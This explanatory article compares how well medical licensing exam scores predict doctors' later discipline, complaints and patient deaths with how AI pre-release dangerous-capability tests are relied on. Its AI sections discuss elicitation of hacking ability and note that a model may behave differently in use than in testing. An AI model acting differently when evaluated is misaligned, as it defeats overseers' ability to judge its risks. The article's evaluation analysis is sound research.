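# Do Pre-Release Tests of AI Models Predict Real-World Behavior? Evidence from Studies of Licensing Exams

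## Licensing exams, AI release tests and predictive validity

A licensing exam is a test that a person must pass before a regulator allows them to practice a profession. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Both are given before the person starts practicing or the model is released, to protect the public afterwards. Both rely on the assumption that performance on the test predicts what happens later. A test's predictive validity is how well it predicts those later outcomes.

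Researchers have checked whether licensing exams predict doctors' later performance by linking the exam scores of hundreds of thousands of people to later disciplinary records and patient deaths. Such work has barely begun for AI models, yet companies and governments already base release decisions on pre-release tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) described how the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI relied on these tests. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but it had still not published the document in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

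### Medical exams

Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts, called Steps. State medical boards use the results when they decide whom to license. USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) gives the current format. Step 1 covers the basic sciences in about 280 multiple-choice questions. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) has about 316 questions on the care of patients under supervision. Step 3 covers unsupervised practice and takes two days, with about 412 questions and 13 or 14 computer-simulated cases. Candidates may retake a Step that they fail, but those who fail any one Step four times can no longer take any of the three.

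One question in USMLE's *Step 2 CK Sample Test Questions* is about a 10-year-old boy who had hives, hoarseness and light-headedness after a bee sting. He has been stung three times in the past year, with a worse reaction each time. The candidate must choose which of five options would best prevent future harm. The options include avoiding places with bees and carrying antihistamine tablets, and the correct answer is to carry self-injectable epinephrine.

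Most candidates pass Step 2 CK. USMLE's *Performance Data* puts the 2024–25 pass rate at 98% for first-time takers from American MD programs and 90% for those from schools abroad. Since January 2022, USMLE has reported Step 1 results only as pass or fail, according to its *Examination Results and Scoring*, so research that uses numerical Step 1 scores covers doctors who took the exam before then.

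Much of the British research concerns certification exams, which doctors take some years after qualifying to become general practitioners or hospital specialists. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues studied two of these exams in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (2018). The MRCGP, the membership exam of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), then consisted of a 200-question knowledge test and a clinical exam in which candidates saw actors playing patients at 13 stations. The MRCP(UK), the equivalent for hospital physicians, had two long multiple-choice papers and a clinical exam called PACES, which covered physical examination, diagnosis, management, history-taking and communication. The MRCP(UK) still has those three parts (MRCP(UK), 2026), but the MRCGP has changed more. RCGP cut the knowledge test to 160 questions in October 2025. The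 pandemic ended the in-person clinical exam (RCGP, 2024), and its eventual successor has twelve acted consultations of twelve minutes each (RCGP, *Drivers for change*).

Britain also has licensing exams in the strict sense. Many doctors who trained abroad must pass the Professional and Linguistic Assessments Board (PLAB) test. In 2018 it had a 200-question paper and 18 acted scenarios, according to *The International Landscape of Medical Licensing Examinations* (Price, Lynn and colleagues, 2018). Students at British medical schools now face the Medical Licensing Assessment (MLA). *Taking the MLA*, from the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors, says it consists of a knowledge test and a clinical test. The University of Buckingham tells its students that the MLA applies to those graduating in 2024–25 or later, so the first cohorts have had little time to build a record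 in practice.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the candidate is an AI model and the questions are tasks that an attacker might want done. A typical item in a hacking test gives the model a program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets data spill from one area of memory into the next. The model succeeds if it finds a way to exploit it. Other evaluations cover biological weapons or the manipulation of people.

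A model's score depends heavily on how well testers draw out its full ability with prompts, software tools or further training, which the field calls elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in one set of tests. When another team gave it better tools, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Medical examiners do nothing comparable, because candidates have every reason to do their best without help.

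A high score on a licensing exam allows a doctor to practice, whereas a high score on a hacking test is a reason to delay an AI model or add safeguards. A company that releases a model because it scored low is relying on the model's failure to show an ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this is weak evidence, because success on a task proves that a model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask.

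### What predictive validity is

Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the point of any test is prediction. Calling a system fit for its purpose means predicting that it will perform acceptably on future tasks. Universities likewise use admission tests to predict how applicants will do once they arrive.

A test can cover the right content and give consistent scores but still predict poorly. To check the USMLE's content, at least two committees of experts review every question and revise or discard those that no longer match medical practice. This is good evidence that the exam covers the right medicine. Another check is reliability, which is whether the same person would get about the same score on another set of questions. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026) puts the typical error at 8 points. Its sample candidate scored 219, one point above the pass mark, but would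 score between 211 and 227 on a new set of questions only about two-thirds of the time, and so could easily have failed.

Neither check uses information about what doctors do later. If most serious harm to patients came from exhaustion, drinking or understaffed wards, an exam with excellent questions and stable scores might be unrelated to harm. Scores might also be related to conduct that the exam barely tests. For example, the GMC can sanction a doctor for dishonesty or a criminal conviction, which a multiple-choice paper on medicine hardly covers, but the same habits might affect both scores and sanctions. Only a comparison of scores with doctors' later records can show whether they are related.

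A forecast that works in one setting may also fail in another. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, mostly because it cannot read. A test built for people may likewise measure something else in an AI model. Separately, a model may behave differently in use than in a laboratory. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but the tasks in real attacks are not drawn from it.

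### The terms and the statistics

The *predictor* is the test score. The *criterion* is the later outcome researchers compare it with, such as disciplinary action, a patient's death or a model's misbehavior in use. The *pass mark* is the score at which the decision changes. For an AI test, it is the threshold that triggers safeguards or delays release.

The *base rate* is how common the outcome is in the whole group. Wakeford and colleagues counted 6,158 doctors with a sanction among the 380,583 on the British register, a base rate of 1.6%. The rate depends on how long the doctors have been at risk. It was 0.5% for those in their first decade after graduation and 3.1% for those in their fifth. It also depends on how the outcome is recorded. A British sanction begins with a complaint, so harm that nobody reports is not counted.

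Exams use different scales, so researchers compare their results using the *standard deviation* (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the mean and about 95% within two. On Step 2 CK the mean is 250 and the SD is 15, so the pass mark of 218 is a little more than two SDs below the mean.

An example with invented numbers makes the remaining measures easier to understand. In it, 32,000 doctors passed the exam, their scores have that same mean and SD, and some were later disciplined.

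| Score | Distance from the mean | Doctors | Later disciplined | Share disciplined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 2 SDs below | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| 235 | 1 SD below | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| 250 | at the mean | 12,000 | 120 | 1% |
| 265 | 1 SD above | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 280 | 2 SDs above | 2,000 | 5 | 0.25% |

The base rate is 405 in 32,000, or about 1.3%. The *odds* of discipline are the number disciplined divided by the number not disciplined. The odds are 120 to 11,880, or 0.0101, at a score of 250, and 160 to 7,840, or 0.0204, at 235. Dividing the second by the first gives an *odds ratio* of about 2 for each SD lower. When an outcome is this rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so a doctor one SD lower is about twice as likely to face discipline.

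Researchers estimate the odds ratio with a model called logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

log(odds) = *a* + *b* × (score in SDs)

The odds ratio per SD is *e* raised to the power *b*. Here *b* is about −0.69, which gives an odds ratio of 0.5 for each SD higher, or equivalently 2 for each SD lower. The ratios multiply with each additional SD, so their size depends on the distance a study reports. Wakeford and colleagues compared doctors at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are almost four SDs apart on a bell curve. Over that distance, the same relationship that gives an odds ratio of 2 per SD gives one of about 15.

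The *AUC*, or area under the curve, measures how well scores separate the two groups. In the example, a randomly chosen disciplined doctor has a lower score than a randomly chosen doctor from the other group 56% of the time, the same score 25% of the time and a higher score 19% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.68. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A predictor with an odds ratio of 2 is powerful for comparing large groups but much less useful for judging one person. Of the doctors who scored 220, 96% were never disciplined, and about two in five of all disciplined doctors scored at or above the mean. This is hard to avoid when discipline is so rare.

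### Three separate questions

Arguments about exams often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first is that scores correlate with outcomes among the people admitted. Most of the research on doctors tests this claim, because doing so only requires linking exam records to later records. The correlation may have several causes. Price and colleagues note that the best scorers tend to get the best jobs, and a well-run hospital may improve patient outcomes and reduce complaints whoever works there. The AI counterpart would be a finding that models with higher scores on a hacking test are used in more, or worse, real attacks.

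It is harder to tell whether the pass mark is in the right place. In the invented example, a pass mark just above 220 would have shut out 2,000 doctors, of whom 80 were later disciplined and 1,920 were not. Whether that would have been better for patients overall depends on how much harm the 80 did, how much good the 1,920 did, and how many would have retaken the exam and passed. The scores may also show no natural break at which to set the mark. Wakeford and colleagues found that the log odds of a sanction fell in a straight line over the whole range of marks. Evidence is also scarcest where it would help most, because people who never pass have no record of practice. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) lists panels of physicians and educators, surveys, trends in scores and the precision of the test as the basis for raising the mark from 214 to 218,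 but does not list patient outcomes.

The third claim, that having the gate reduces harm, does not follow from the other two. Exam scores might predict disciplinary action well, yet the exam might prevent little of it if medical schools would have failed the same students anyway. The exam might also do good by making students study, even if scores predict nothing among those who pass. To test the third claim, researchers have to compare places or periods with and without the exam, and such evidence is scarce. Price and colleagues cite a systematic review that found a correlation between licensing scores and later performance but no solid evidence that adopting a national exam raises standards. The same difficulty applies to a release gate for AI. In addition, holding back a dangerous model protects few people if attackers can get the same help from another company's model.

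## Exam scores and later disciplinary action

Studies in the United States and Britain have found that doctors who score higher on their exams face disciplinary action less often. The studies cover written exams and simulated consultations, and include both new doctors and specialists. The association is too weak to be of much use in predicting whether a particular doctor will be disciplined. Its cause is also unclear, because many sanctions involve dishonesty, illness or crime, which the exams barely test.

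### The American licensing exam

State medical boards can reprimand doctors, restrict their work or take their licenses away. *Exploring the Relationships Between USMLE Performance and Disciplinary Action in Practice* (Cuddy, Young and colleagues, 2017) linked the boards' records to the exam scores of 164,725 graduates of American medical schools. The boards had disciplined 1.3% of them. For each additional standard deviation (SD) on Step 2 CK, the exam on patient care, the odds of discipline were a quarter lower (odds ratio 0.75). The predicted risk was 1.2% for a doctor one SD below the mean and 0.8% for a doctor one SD above it, a slightly smaller gap than the odds ratio alone implies.

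If the scores of disciplined doctors and other doctors follow separate bell curves of equal width, an odds ratio of 0.75 per SD corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58, which is a little better than guessing.

Doctors with low scores on either Step 1, the basic science exam, or Step 2 CK were disciplined more. But Step 1 scores added nothing to the prediction once the researchers knew a doctor's Step 2 CK score. People who do well on one exam tend to do well on the other, and Step 2 CK scores already included the information about later discipline that Step 1 scores provided.

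In *An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores and Likelihood* (2022), Cuddy and other researchers studied 275,392 doctors who passed Step 3, the last exam in the series, between 2000 and 2017. Each additional SD on Step 3 was associated with 23% lower odds of discipline, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on the other two exams, the doctor's specialty and the board responsible. Step 2 CK scores still helped predict discipline, and Step 1 scores again did not. Within Step 3, each additional SD on the multiple-choice questions was associated with 17% lower odds, compared with 11% for the computer-simulated cases. The case score is probably less precise, because Step 3 has only about a dozen cases and more than 400 questions, and this would weaken its correlation with any outcome. That could explain the surprising result that the cases predicted discipline less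 well, if they are closer to real practice.

*Multiple United States Medical Licensing Examination Attempts and the Estimated Risk of Disciplinary Actions* (Arnhart, Cuddy and colleagues, 2021) found that doctors who had needed more attempts to pass a Step had slightly higher odds of discipline.

Osteopathic doctors, who train at separate American schools, have their own licensing exam, COMLEX-USA. Roberts and colleagues reported that those with higher COMLEX scores also faced less discipline, and the board that runs the exam publicized the result while defending its in-person clinical test. *Journal Club* (2020), from the blog The Sheriff of Sodium, questioned whether the study showed that patients benefit from that test. The objection is fair because a correlation does not show that requiring the test prevents harm.

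### The British exams

Wakeford and colleagues linked doctors' first-attempt scores on the MRCGP and MRCP(UK) certification exams to sanctions data from 2008 to 2017. Across the five exams, sanctioned doctors scored an average of 0.68 SD lower than the others.

| Exam | Format | Doctors | Sanctioned | Gap in average score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCGP knowledge test | Written | 27,561 | 423 | 0.73 SD | 0.69 |
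| MRCGP clinical exam | Acted consultations | 17,365 | 238 | 0.81 SD | 0.71 |
| MRCP(UK) Part 1 | Written | 37,358 | 424 | 0.62 SD | 0.67 |
| MRCP(UK) Part 2 | Written | 28,285 | 274 | 0.54 SD | 0.65 |
| MRCP(UK) PACES | Clinical | 27,040 | 289 | 0.70 SD | 0.68 |

The odds of a sanction were about 12 times as high for doctors at the 2.5th percentile of exam scores as for those at the 97.5th, but most doctors with very low scores had no sanction. For the MRCGP knowledge test, the fitted equation gives a risk of about 4% for a doctor two standard deviations below the mean, 1.3% at the mean and 0.4% two standard deviations above it.

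The clinical exams predicted sanctions better than the written ones. When Wakeford and colleagues put both MRCGP exams into one model, scoring one SD higher on the clinical exam was associated with 43% lower odds of a sanction, compared with 26% for the knowledge test. For the MRCP(UK), the figures were 39% for the clinical exam (PACES) and 19% for the written Part 1. These models used estimated scores for doctors who had not taken every part, but the clinical exams also had the higher AUC when the comparison included only doctors who had taken both kinds.

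The British associations look much stronger than the American ones, partly because the British samples mix doctors trained in Britain with doctors trained abroad, who had lower marks and more sanctions. After Wakeford and colleagues adjusted for place of training, sex and time since qualifying, the odds ratios for the MRCP(UK) papers rose from about 0.55 to about 0.69 per SD, much closer to the American 0.75. Sanctioned doctors still had lower average scores on all five papers in each of six groups defined by sex, place of training and, for British graduates, ethnicity. The British samples also include doctors who failed a certification exam, because they can go on practicing, whereas the American studies include only people who passed the licensing exam.

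Doctors take certification exams after they start work, so the stress of an investigation might have lowered their scores. Wakeford and colleagues checked this for the MRCGP knowledge test. The 162 doctors who took it at least two years before their sanction scored 0.75 SD below the mean, while the 74 who took it at least two years after a sanction scored 0.37 SD below. The stress of an investigation therefore cannot explain most of the low scores.

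A licensing exam avoids most of this problem, since doctors must pass it before they practice. In *Predicting fitness to practise events in international medical graduates*, Tiffin, Paton and colleagues (2017) followed 27,330 doctors who had qualified outside the European Economic Area. All had registered in Britain by passing PLAB, which has a written Part 1 and a practical Part 2. Between 2006 and 2011, complaints against 210 of them ended in a sanction or warning. The researchers report hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in different groups and are close to odds ratios when events are rare.

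Each additional point on Part 2 was associated with a 6% lower risk of disciplinary action. This equals a reduction of about 25% per standard deviation (4.6 points), similar to the result for Step 2 CK. Part 1 scores predicted little once the model included Part 2, sex, age and spoken English. Repeated failure predicted risk more clearly. Doctors who needed at least four attempts at Part 1 had about twice the risk of those who passed first time, and those who needed three or more at Part 2 had about two and a half times the risk.

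Sex predicted sanctions better than most of the scores. Men had 2.6 times the risk of women in the same model, and Wakeford and colleagues found a similar ratio across the entire British register. Sex does not measure competence, so a variable can predict discipline well without being a sensible basis for licensing.

### Certification in three American specialties

In the United States, the boards that certify specialists have compared doctors who passed their exams easily with those who struggled or never passed. *Association Between American Board of Surgery Initial Certification and Risk of Receiving Severe Disciplinary Actions* (2020) covers 44,290 surgeons who attempted certification between 1976 and 2017. Surgeons who never became certified received severe actions against their licenses at a rate of 2.49 per 1,000 surgeons per year, compared with 0.77 for certified surgeons. Surgeons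 who had repeated fewer exams also had lower rates.

*Association between American Board of Emergency Medicine certification performance and severe state medical licensure actions* (Reisdorff, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gradient among 35,321 emergency physicians, who must pass a written exam and then an oral one. The study counted only cases in which a doctor was denied a license, lost it, gave it up or had it suspended.

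| Exam record | Doctors | With a severe action | Rate per 1,000 doctors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both exams at the first attempt | 30,058 | 274 | 0.52 |
| Passed after repeating one or both | 4,694 | 96 | 1.02 |
| Never certified | 569 | 23 | 1.88 |

The doctors who never gained certification had more than three times the risk faced by those who passed both exams on the first attempt, but they were so few that they made up only 6% of the doctors with severe actions. About 70% of the doctors with severe actions had passed both exams on the first attempt. A stricter exam that kept out every doctor who never passed would therefore not have prevented most of the serious cases.

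*Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training and Subsequent Disciplinary Action by State Licensing Boards* (Papadakis, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) examined whether internists' records from residency, the supervised training after medical school, predicted discipline. Internists who did poorly on the certification exam had a higher risk of discipline. American internists certified since 1990 must pass another exam every ten years. Among 47,971 general internists, those who had not passed it within ten years of certification had about twice the risk of those who had.

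### From complaint to sanction

All these studies use disciplinary action as their outcome, so their results depend on which doctors come to a regulator's attention and what the regulator then does. In Britain, anyone can raise a concern with the GMC, including patients, colleagues, employers and the police. Staff close cases that could not show a doctor is unfit to practice, or pass them to the doctor's employer. The GMC investigates the more serious cases, and two case examiners, one a doctor and one a layperson, review the results. They can close the case, issue a warning or agree with the doctor on limits to their work, such as not performing a certain operation. They may refer the most serious cases to an independent tribunal, which can suspend doctors or strike them off the register.

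Few complaints lead to a sanction or warning. Tiffin and colleagues had records of concerns about 1,182 international graduates, of whom 215 (18%) eventually received a sanction or warning, including five whose cases predated the main analysis. Among British graduates, 342 of 2,136 (16%) did. The rate depended heavily on the kind of allegation.

| Allegation | International graduates accused | Sanctioned or warned | British graduates accused | Sanctioned or warned |
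|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical care | 360 | 43 (12%) | 663 | 41 (6%) |
| Honesty and integrity | 389 | 162 (42%) | 593 | 271 (46%) |
| The doctor's own health | 55 | 33 (60%) | 185 | 113 (61%) |
| Relationship with patients | 145 | 14 (10%) | 307 | 16 (5%) |
| Relationship with colleagues | 89 | 32 (36%) | 97 | 23 (24%) |

Complaints about clinical care were common but seldom led to a sanction or warning. Complaints about honesty were about as common among international graduates and led to one more than three times as often. As a result, only 12 of the 215 cases that ended in a sanction or warning were purely clinical. Another 31 combined clinical and other concerns, and 172 had no clinical element. Most clinical complaints may have been minor or mistaken, or the GMC may have found bad care harder to prove than a false statement on a job application. Either way, British sanctions mainly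 record misconduct or ill health and are a poor measure of how often doctors harm patients through ignorance.

Complaints alone would be a worse criterion. Tiffin and colleagues found that international graduates with lower English reading and listening scores were more likely to receive a complaint. But among those who had received one, English scores did not predict who would be sanctioned. Misunderstandings between doctors and patients may explain some of the unfounded complaints.

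American boards seem to punish a different mix of offenses. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* (2024) reports 6,655 offenses in 3,128 proceedings in the five most populous states. Negligence made up 28.7% of them, poor record-keeping 14.9%, inappropriate prescribing 13.5%, crime 9.0%, drug and alcohol abuse 4.8%, and improper relations with patients 3.0%. Knowing more medicine might prevent some of the negligence and bad prescribing. But researchers classify these cases differently. A doctor who overprescribes opioids may not know the risks, or may know them and want the fees.

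### Why exam scores might predict misconduct

The simplest explanation is that doctors who know less medicine make more mistakes and are disciplined for them. The American results fit this fairly well. Negligence is the most common offense in the large states, and the exams on patient care predict discipline better than Step 1, the exam on basic science. If scores mattered only as a sign of general intelligence or hard work, Step 1 should have predicted discipline about as well as Step 2 CK. The comparison is an imperfect test, because candidates usually take Step 1 earlier, and an older score may be less informative whatever its subject.

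Lack of knowledge explains the British results less well, since so few of the sanctions concerned clinical care. If it were the main cause, doctors sanctioned for clinical failings should have had lower PLAB scores than those sanctioned for conduct alone. Tiffin and colleagues found no significant difference, but only 43 of their cases had any clinical element, so they could easily have missed a real one. They suggest that knowledge could matter indirectly, if doubts about a doctor's competence prompt closer scrutiny that uncovers unrelated misconduct.

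Wakeford and colleagues argue instead that passing these exams takes conscientiousness, because candidates must read and practice for years, mostly unsupervised, and that the same trait makes doctors trustworthy. This would explain how a multiple-choice exam on medicine could predict dishonesty. Neither they nor Tiffin and colleagues measured conscientiousness, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

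Data on internists who had to retake an exam every ten years provide some evidence that conscientiousness does not fully explain the link between exam results and discipline. Adjusting for supervisors' ratings of their professionalism during residency left the doubled risk almost unchanged. Internists who took the exam and failed were also disciplined at about the same rate as those who never took it. If taking the exam were mainly a sign of diligence, those who failed should have been disciplined less often. But a doctor who takes the exam without studying is not very diligent either, and one supervisor's rating is a crude measure of character.

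Conscientiousness also does not readily explain why clinical exams predicted sanctions better than written ones, since candidates have to study for both. Tiffin and colleagues think that Part 2 of PLAB, the practical part, measures how doctors deal with people, including the actors who play patients. Among doctors who had already attracted a complaint, a higher Part 2 score went with a lower risk of a sanction, while the Part 1 score made no significant difference. But doctors with better *spoken* English had a higher risk, by about 49% for each band on the nine-band scale. The researchers had not expected this. They speculate that fluent doctors might try to talk their way out of trouble, or that colleagues might overestimate them and offer less help, but they had no data to test either idea.

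A third possibility is that low scorers end up in worse jobs, such as posts in understaffed hospitals or unpopular specialties, where any doctor would attract more complaints. Specialty alone does not explain the association, which remained after the Step 3 researchers adjusted for specialty and also appears within surgery and within emergency medicine. But two doctors in the same specialty can work in very different conditions. The law does not require certification, but according to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, it affects doctors' pay and their access to hospitals and insurers' networks. Some of the excess discipline among surgeons who never gained certification could therefore result from where they had to work.

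This explanation is weaker for emergency physicians who failed an exam and later passed. Reisdorff and colleagues found that these physicians had an 81% higher risk of severe disciplinary action than those who passed on the first attempt, though both groups held the same certificate. Employers might still have preferred candidates who passed on the first attempt, but only if they knew who had.

All of these causes may contribute to the association, but none of the studies can show how much each one does. Their relative importance matters for policy. If knowledge itself protects patients, making candidates learn more should reduce harm. If scores mainly reflect character, an exam could help to screen doctors, but coaching candidates to pass would not make them safer. If the cause is poor working conditions, hospitals would need to improve them.

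### Behavior in medical school

If most sanctions are for misconduct, earlier misconduct should predict them well. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 matched graduates of the same schools and years who had no such record. Graduates whose student files contained written accounts of unprofessional behavior had three times the odds of later discipline (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). Low admission-test scores and poor early grades also predicted discipline, but less strongly.

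The same group's earlier study, *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action by a State Medical Board* (2004), covered alumni who graduated between 1943 and 1989 and found a weaker association. Worrying comments appeared in the files of 38% of the disciplined doctors and 19% of the others, and the adjusted odds ratio was 2.15. None of the other variables was associated with discipline. According to the review *Sex differences in medico-legal action against doctors*, the researchers adjusted for college grades, admission-test scores and failed courses.

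These results support the common view that tests of ability predict conduct only weakly. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (2023) calls past behavior the best predictor of future behavior. It recommends that American boards keep records even of complaints that led to no action, so they can spot doctors who repeatedly commit minor offenses.

But student files are not clearly better than licensing exams at identifying doctors who will later be disciplined. An odds ratio of 3 for having a bad file is not directly comparable to an odds ratio of 0.75 per SD of exam score, and it makes the files seem more predictive than they are. A yes-or-no flag that picks out 38% of disciplined doctors and 19% of the rest has an AUC of about 0.60. That is close to the 0.58 implied for Step 2 CK and below the 0.65 to 0.71 that Wakeford and colleagues found for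 the British exams. The academic measures in the American student files that predicted discipline so poorly were mostly admission tests and school grades, which come long before practice and cover much less clinical medicine than a licensing exam.

A bad student file would also be a poor reason to bar someone from medicine. If boards disciplined 1.3% of graduates, as in Cuddy and colleagues' sample, and the disciplined and undisciplined groups had bad files at the rates found in the 2004 study, about a fifth of all students would have a bad file. Around 97% of those students would never be disciplined. Schools can still use these files in ways that a licensing board cannot use an exam score, because a supervisor can learn from a written account of lying or missed shifts what needs to change.

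## Exam scores, clinical errors and patient deaths

Disciplinary records are an indirect measure of how well doctors treat patients, because many sanctions concern misconduct or the doctor's own illness. Other researchers have compared exam scores with prescriptions, reviews of medical charts and deaths. Patients of higher-scoring doctors tend to get somewhat better care and are slightly less likely to die. The difference in deaths is a few per thousand hospital stays, and better training or better jobs may account for part of it.

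### Quality of care in Canada

Much of the research on everyday care comes from Canada, where public insurance databases record what doctors do for most of their patients. *Association between licensure examination scores and practice in primary care* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2002) followed 912 family doctors who passed Quebec's certification exam between 1990 and 1993. The databases covered 3.4 million patients over the doctors' first four to seven years of practice. An earlier study, *Association between licensing examination scores and resource use and quality of care* (1998), covered only the first 18 months of practice.

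For each additional standard deviation (SD) in doctors' certification exam scores, about 17 more of every 1,000 patients were screened for breast cancer each year. The figure was almost the same for the licensing exam, which the same doctors had taken at the end of medical school. Doctors who did well on questions about diagnosis prescribed more drugs for specific diseases, relative to drugs that only relieve symptoms. Each additional SD in drug knowledge on the licensing exam was associated with a 12% lower rate of prescribing drugs that the patient should not have taken, although the confidence interval ran from a 23% lower rate to no difference. These results are more persuasive than a general correlation because the knowledge tested matches the outcome measured.

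Tamblyn's group then studied complaints against doctors who had taken a clinical exam that Canada had added to its licensing requirements. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practice in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 the provincial regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them, and 17% of the doctors had at least one. More than four in five of these complaints concerned communication or the quality of care, so they come closer to measuring harm to patients than British sanctions do.

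The clinical exam had 20 cases with actors as patients, and three or four of them tested communication. Doctors lost marks for being condescending, for example, or for ignoring a patient's answers. Those in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.3 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.5 for those in the top quarter. Scores on the other parts of the clinical exam did not predict complaints. The table gives the relative rate of complaints for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower, adjusted for sex, specialty, country of training and province. It also gives each part's reliability on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency).

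| Part of the exam | Reliability | Any upheld complaint | Complaint about quality of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written: multiple choice | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.29 (not significant) |
| Written: clinical decisions | 0.64 | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| Clinical: communication | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Clinical: history and examination | 0.66 | 0.98 (not significant) | 1.00 (not significant) |
| Clinical: problem solving | 0.54 | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.01 (not significant) |

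The multiple-choice section was by far the most reliable part, but the clinical decision questions predicted complaints better. These questions covered 36 to 40 cases and asked only about the steps at which a mistake could harm the patient. Tamblyn and colleagues think this is why the questions predicted complaints, and suggest choosing the cases for the clinical exam in the same way. The communication score predicted complaints despite its low reliability, and would probably have predicted them better with more cases.

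Complaints still depend on which patients decide to complain. Wenghofer, Klass and colleagues (2009), in *Doctor scores on national qualifying examinations predict quality of care*, avoided this problem by studying 208 Ontario doctors whom the province had picked at random for inspection. Other doctors reviewed their charts, interviewed them and judged that 15 were giving unacceptable care. Doctors in the bottom quarter on the written exam had 3.4 times the odds of failing this review, and those in the bottom quarter on the clinical exam had 4.2 times the odds. Because only 15 doctors failed, the true ratios could be barely above 1 or greater than 10. Adding clinical exam scores to written exam scores did not significantly improve the prediction.

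Wenghofer and Boulet (2022), in *Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice*, reviewed the Canadian research and found only one study with no significant association between exam scores and later performance. That study concerned antibiotics for viral infections. Higher scorers did not do worse in any study. In the studies that tested for it, the association did not weaken as doctors gained experience. The association also tended to appear where one would expect. In one study, doctors with better communication scores had more patients screened for breast cancer, but overall exam scores made no difference. This makes sense because screening requires a doctor to persuade a healthy person to have a test.

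The review also offers weak evidence against the idea that exams predict discipline mainly because they reward conscientiousness. In the 2007 study, exam scores did not predict complaints about professionalism, which they should have predicted best if conscientiousness were the main link. The evidence is weak because regulators had upheld only 45 of these complaints, and the category included matters such as advertising.

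### Diagnosis and office care in the United States

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) has studied the exams that internists take to keep their certification. *Association Between Primary Care Physician Diagnostic Knowledge And Death, Hospitalisation* (2021) covers 1,410 general internists who had recently taken one of these exams. The researchers selected office visits at which a doctor could easily have missed something serious, such as a visit for dizziness, which can be a sign of a stroke. They compared the doctors' scores on diagnostic questions with what happened to the patients over the next 90 days. There were 2.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 visits among patients who had seen a doctor scoring in the top third than among those who had seen one in the bottom third.

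That difference is large, given that only about 7 patients per 1,000 died. One doctor's knowledge at one visit seems unlikely to change the risk of death by this much, even though a single missed diagnosis can kill. Doctors who know more may also have healthier patients or work in better-run clinics, and adjusting for the characteristics in insurance records cannot fully account for these differences.

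ABIM's earlier research on routine care has the same weakness. Among doctors treating patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, those with the lowest exam scores had a mammography rate 6.2% lower than the highest scorers. On a combined measure of diabetes care, the gap was 5.0%. NBPAS, a rival certifying body, suggests in its critique *Association Between Maintenance of Certification Examination Scores and Quality of Care* that high scorers may be better at organizing an office in which nurses and assistants make sure tests get done. This explanation is plausible for screening, which depends on reminders and follow-up as much as on a doctor's knowledge. It would explain less of the Canadian results on dangerous prescriptions, since the doctor chooses the drug.

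### Deaths in Pennsylvania hospitals

Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014), in *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care*, studied hospital doctors who had trained outside the United States. Patient mortality was about 4% lower for each additional standard deviation in the doctor's Step 2 CK score.

*The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care* (2024), a larger study by Norcini and another team, also included American graduates. It covered 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019 for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The patients were treated by 1,765 physicians, and the researchers averaged each physician's scores on the three Steps. Each additional standard deviation in that average was associated with 5.5% lower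 odds that a patient would die in the hospital.

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed the same data with a model that accounts for the clustering of patients by physician and of physicians by hospital. They kept one hospital stay per patient, which left 150,907 patients, 1,744 physicians and 170 hospitals. The odds of death were 6% lower for each SD increase in USMLE score (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). This is close to the original estimate, so the result does not depend on one choice of model, but the reanalysis is not an independent replication because the patients are largely the same.

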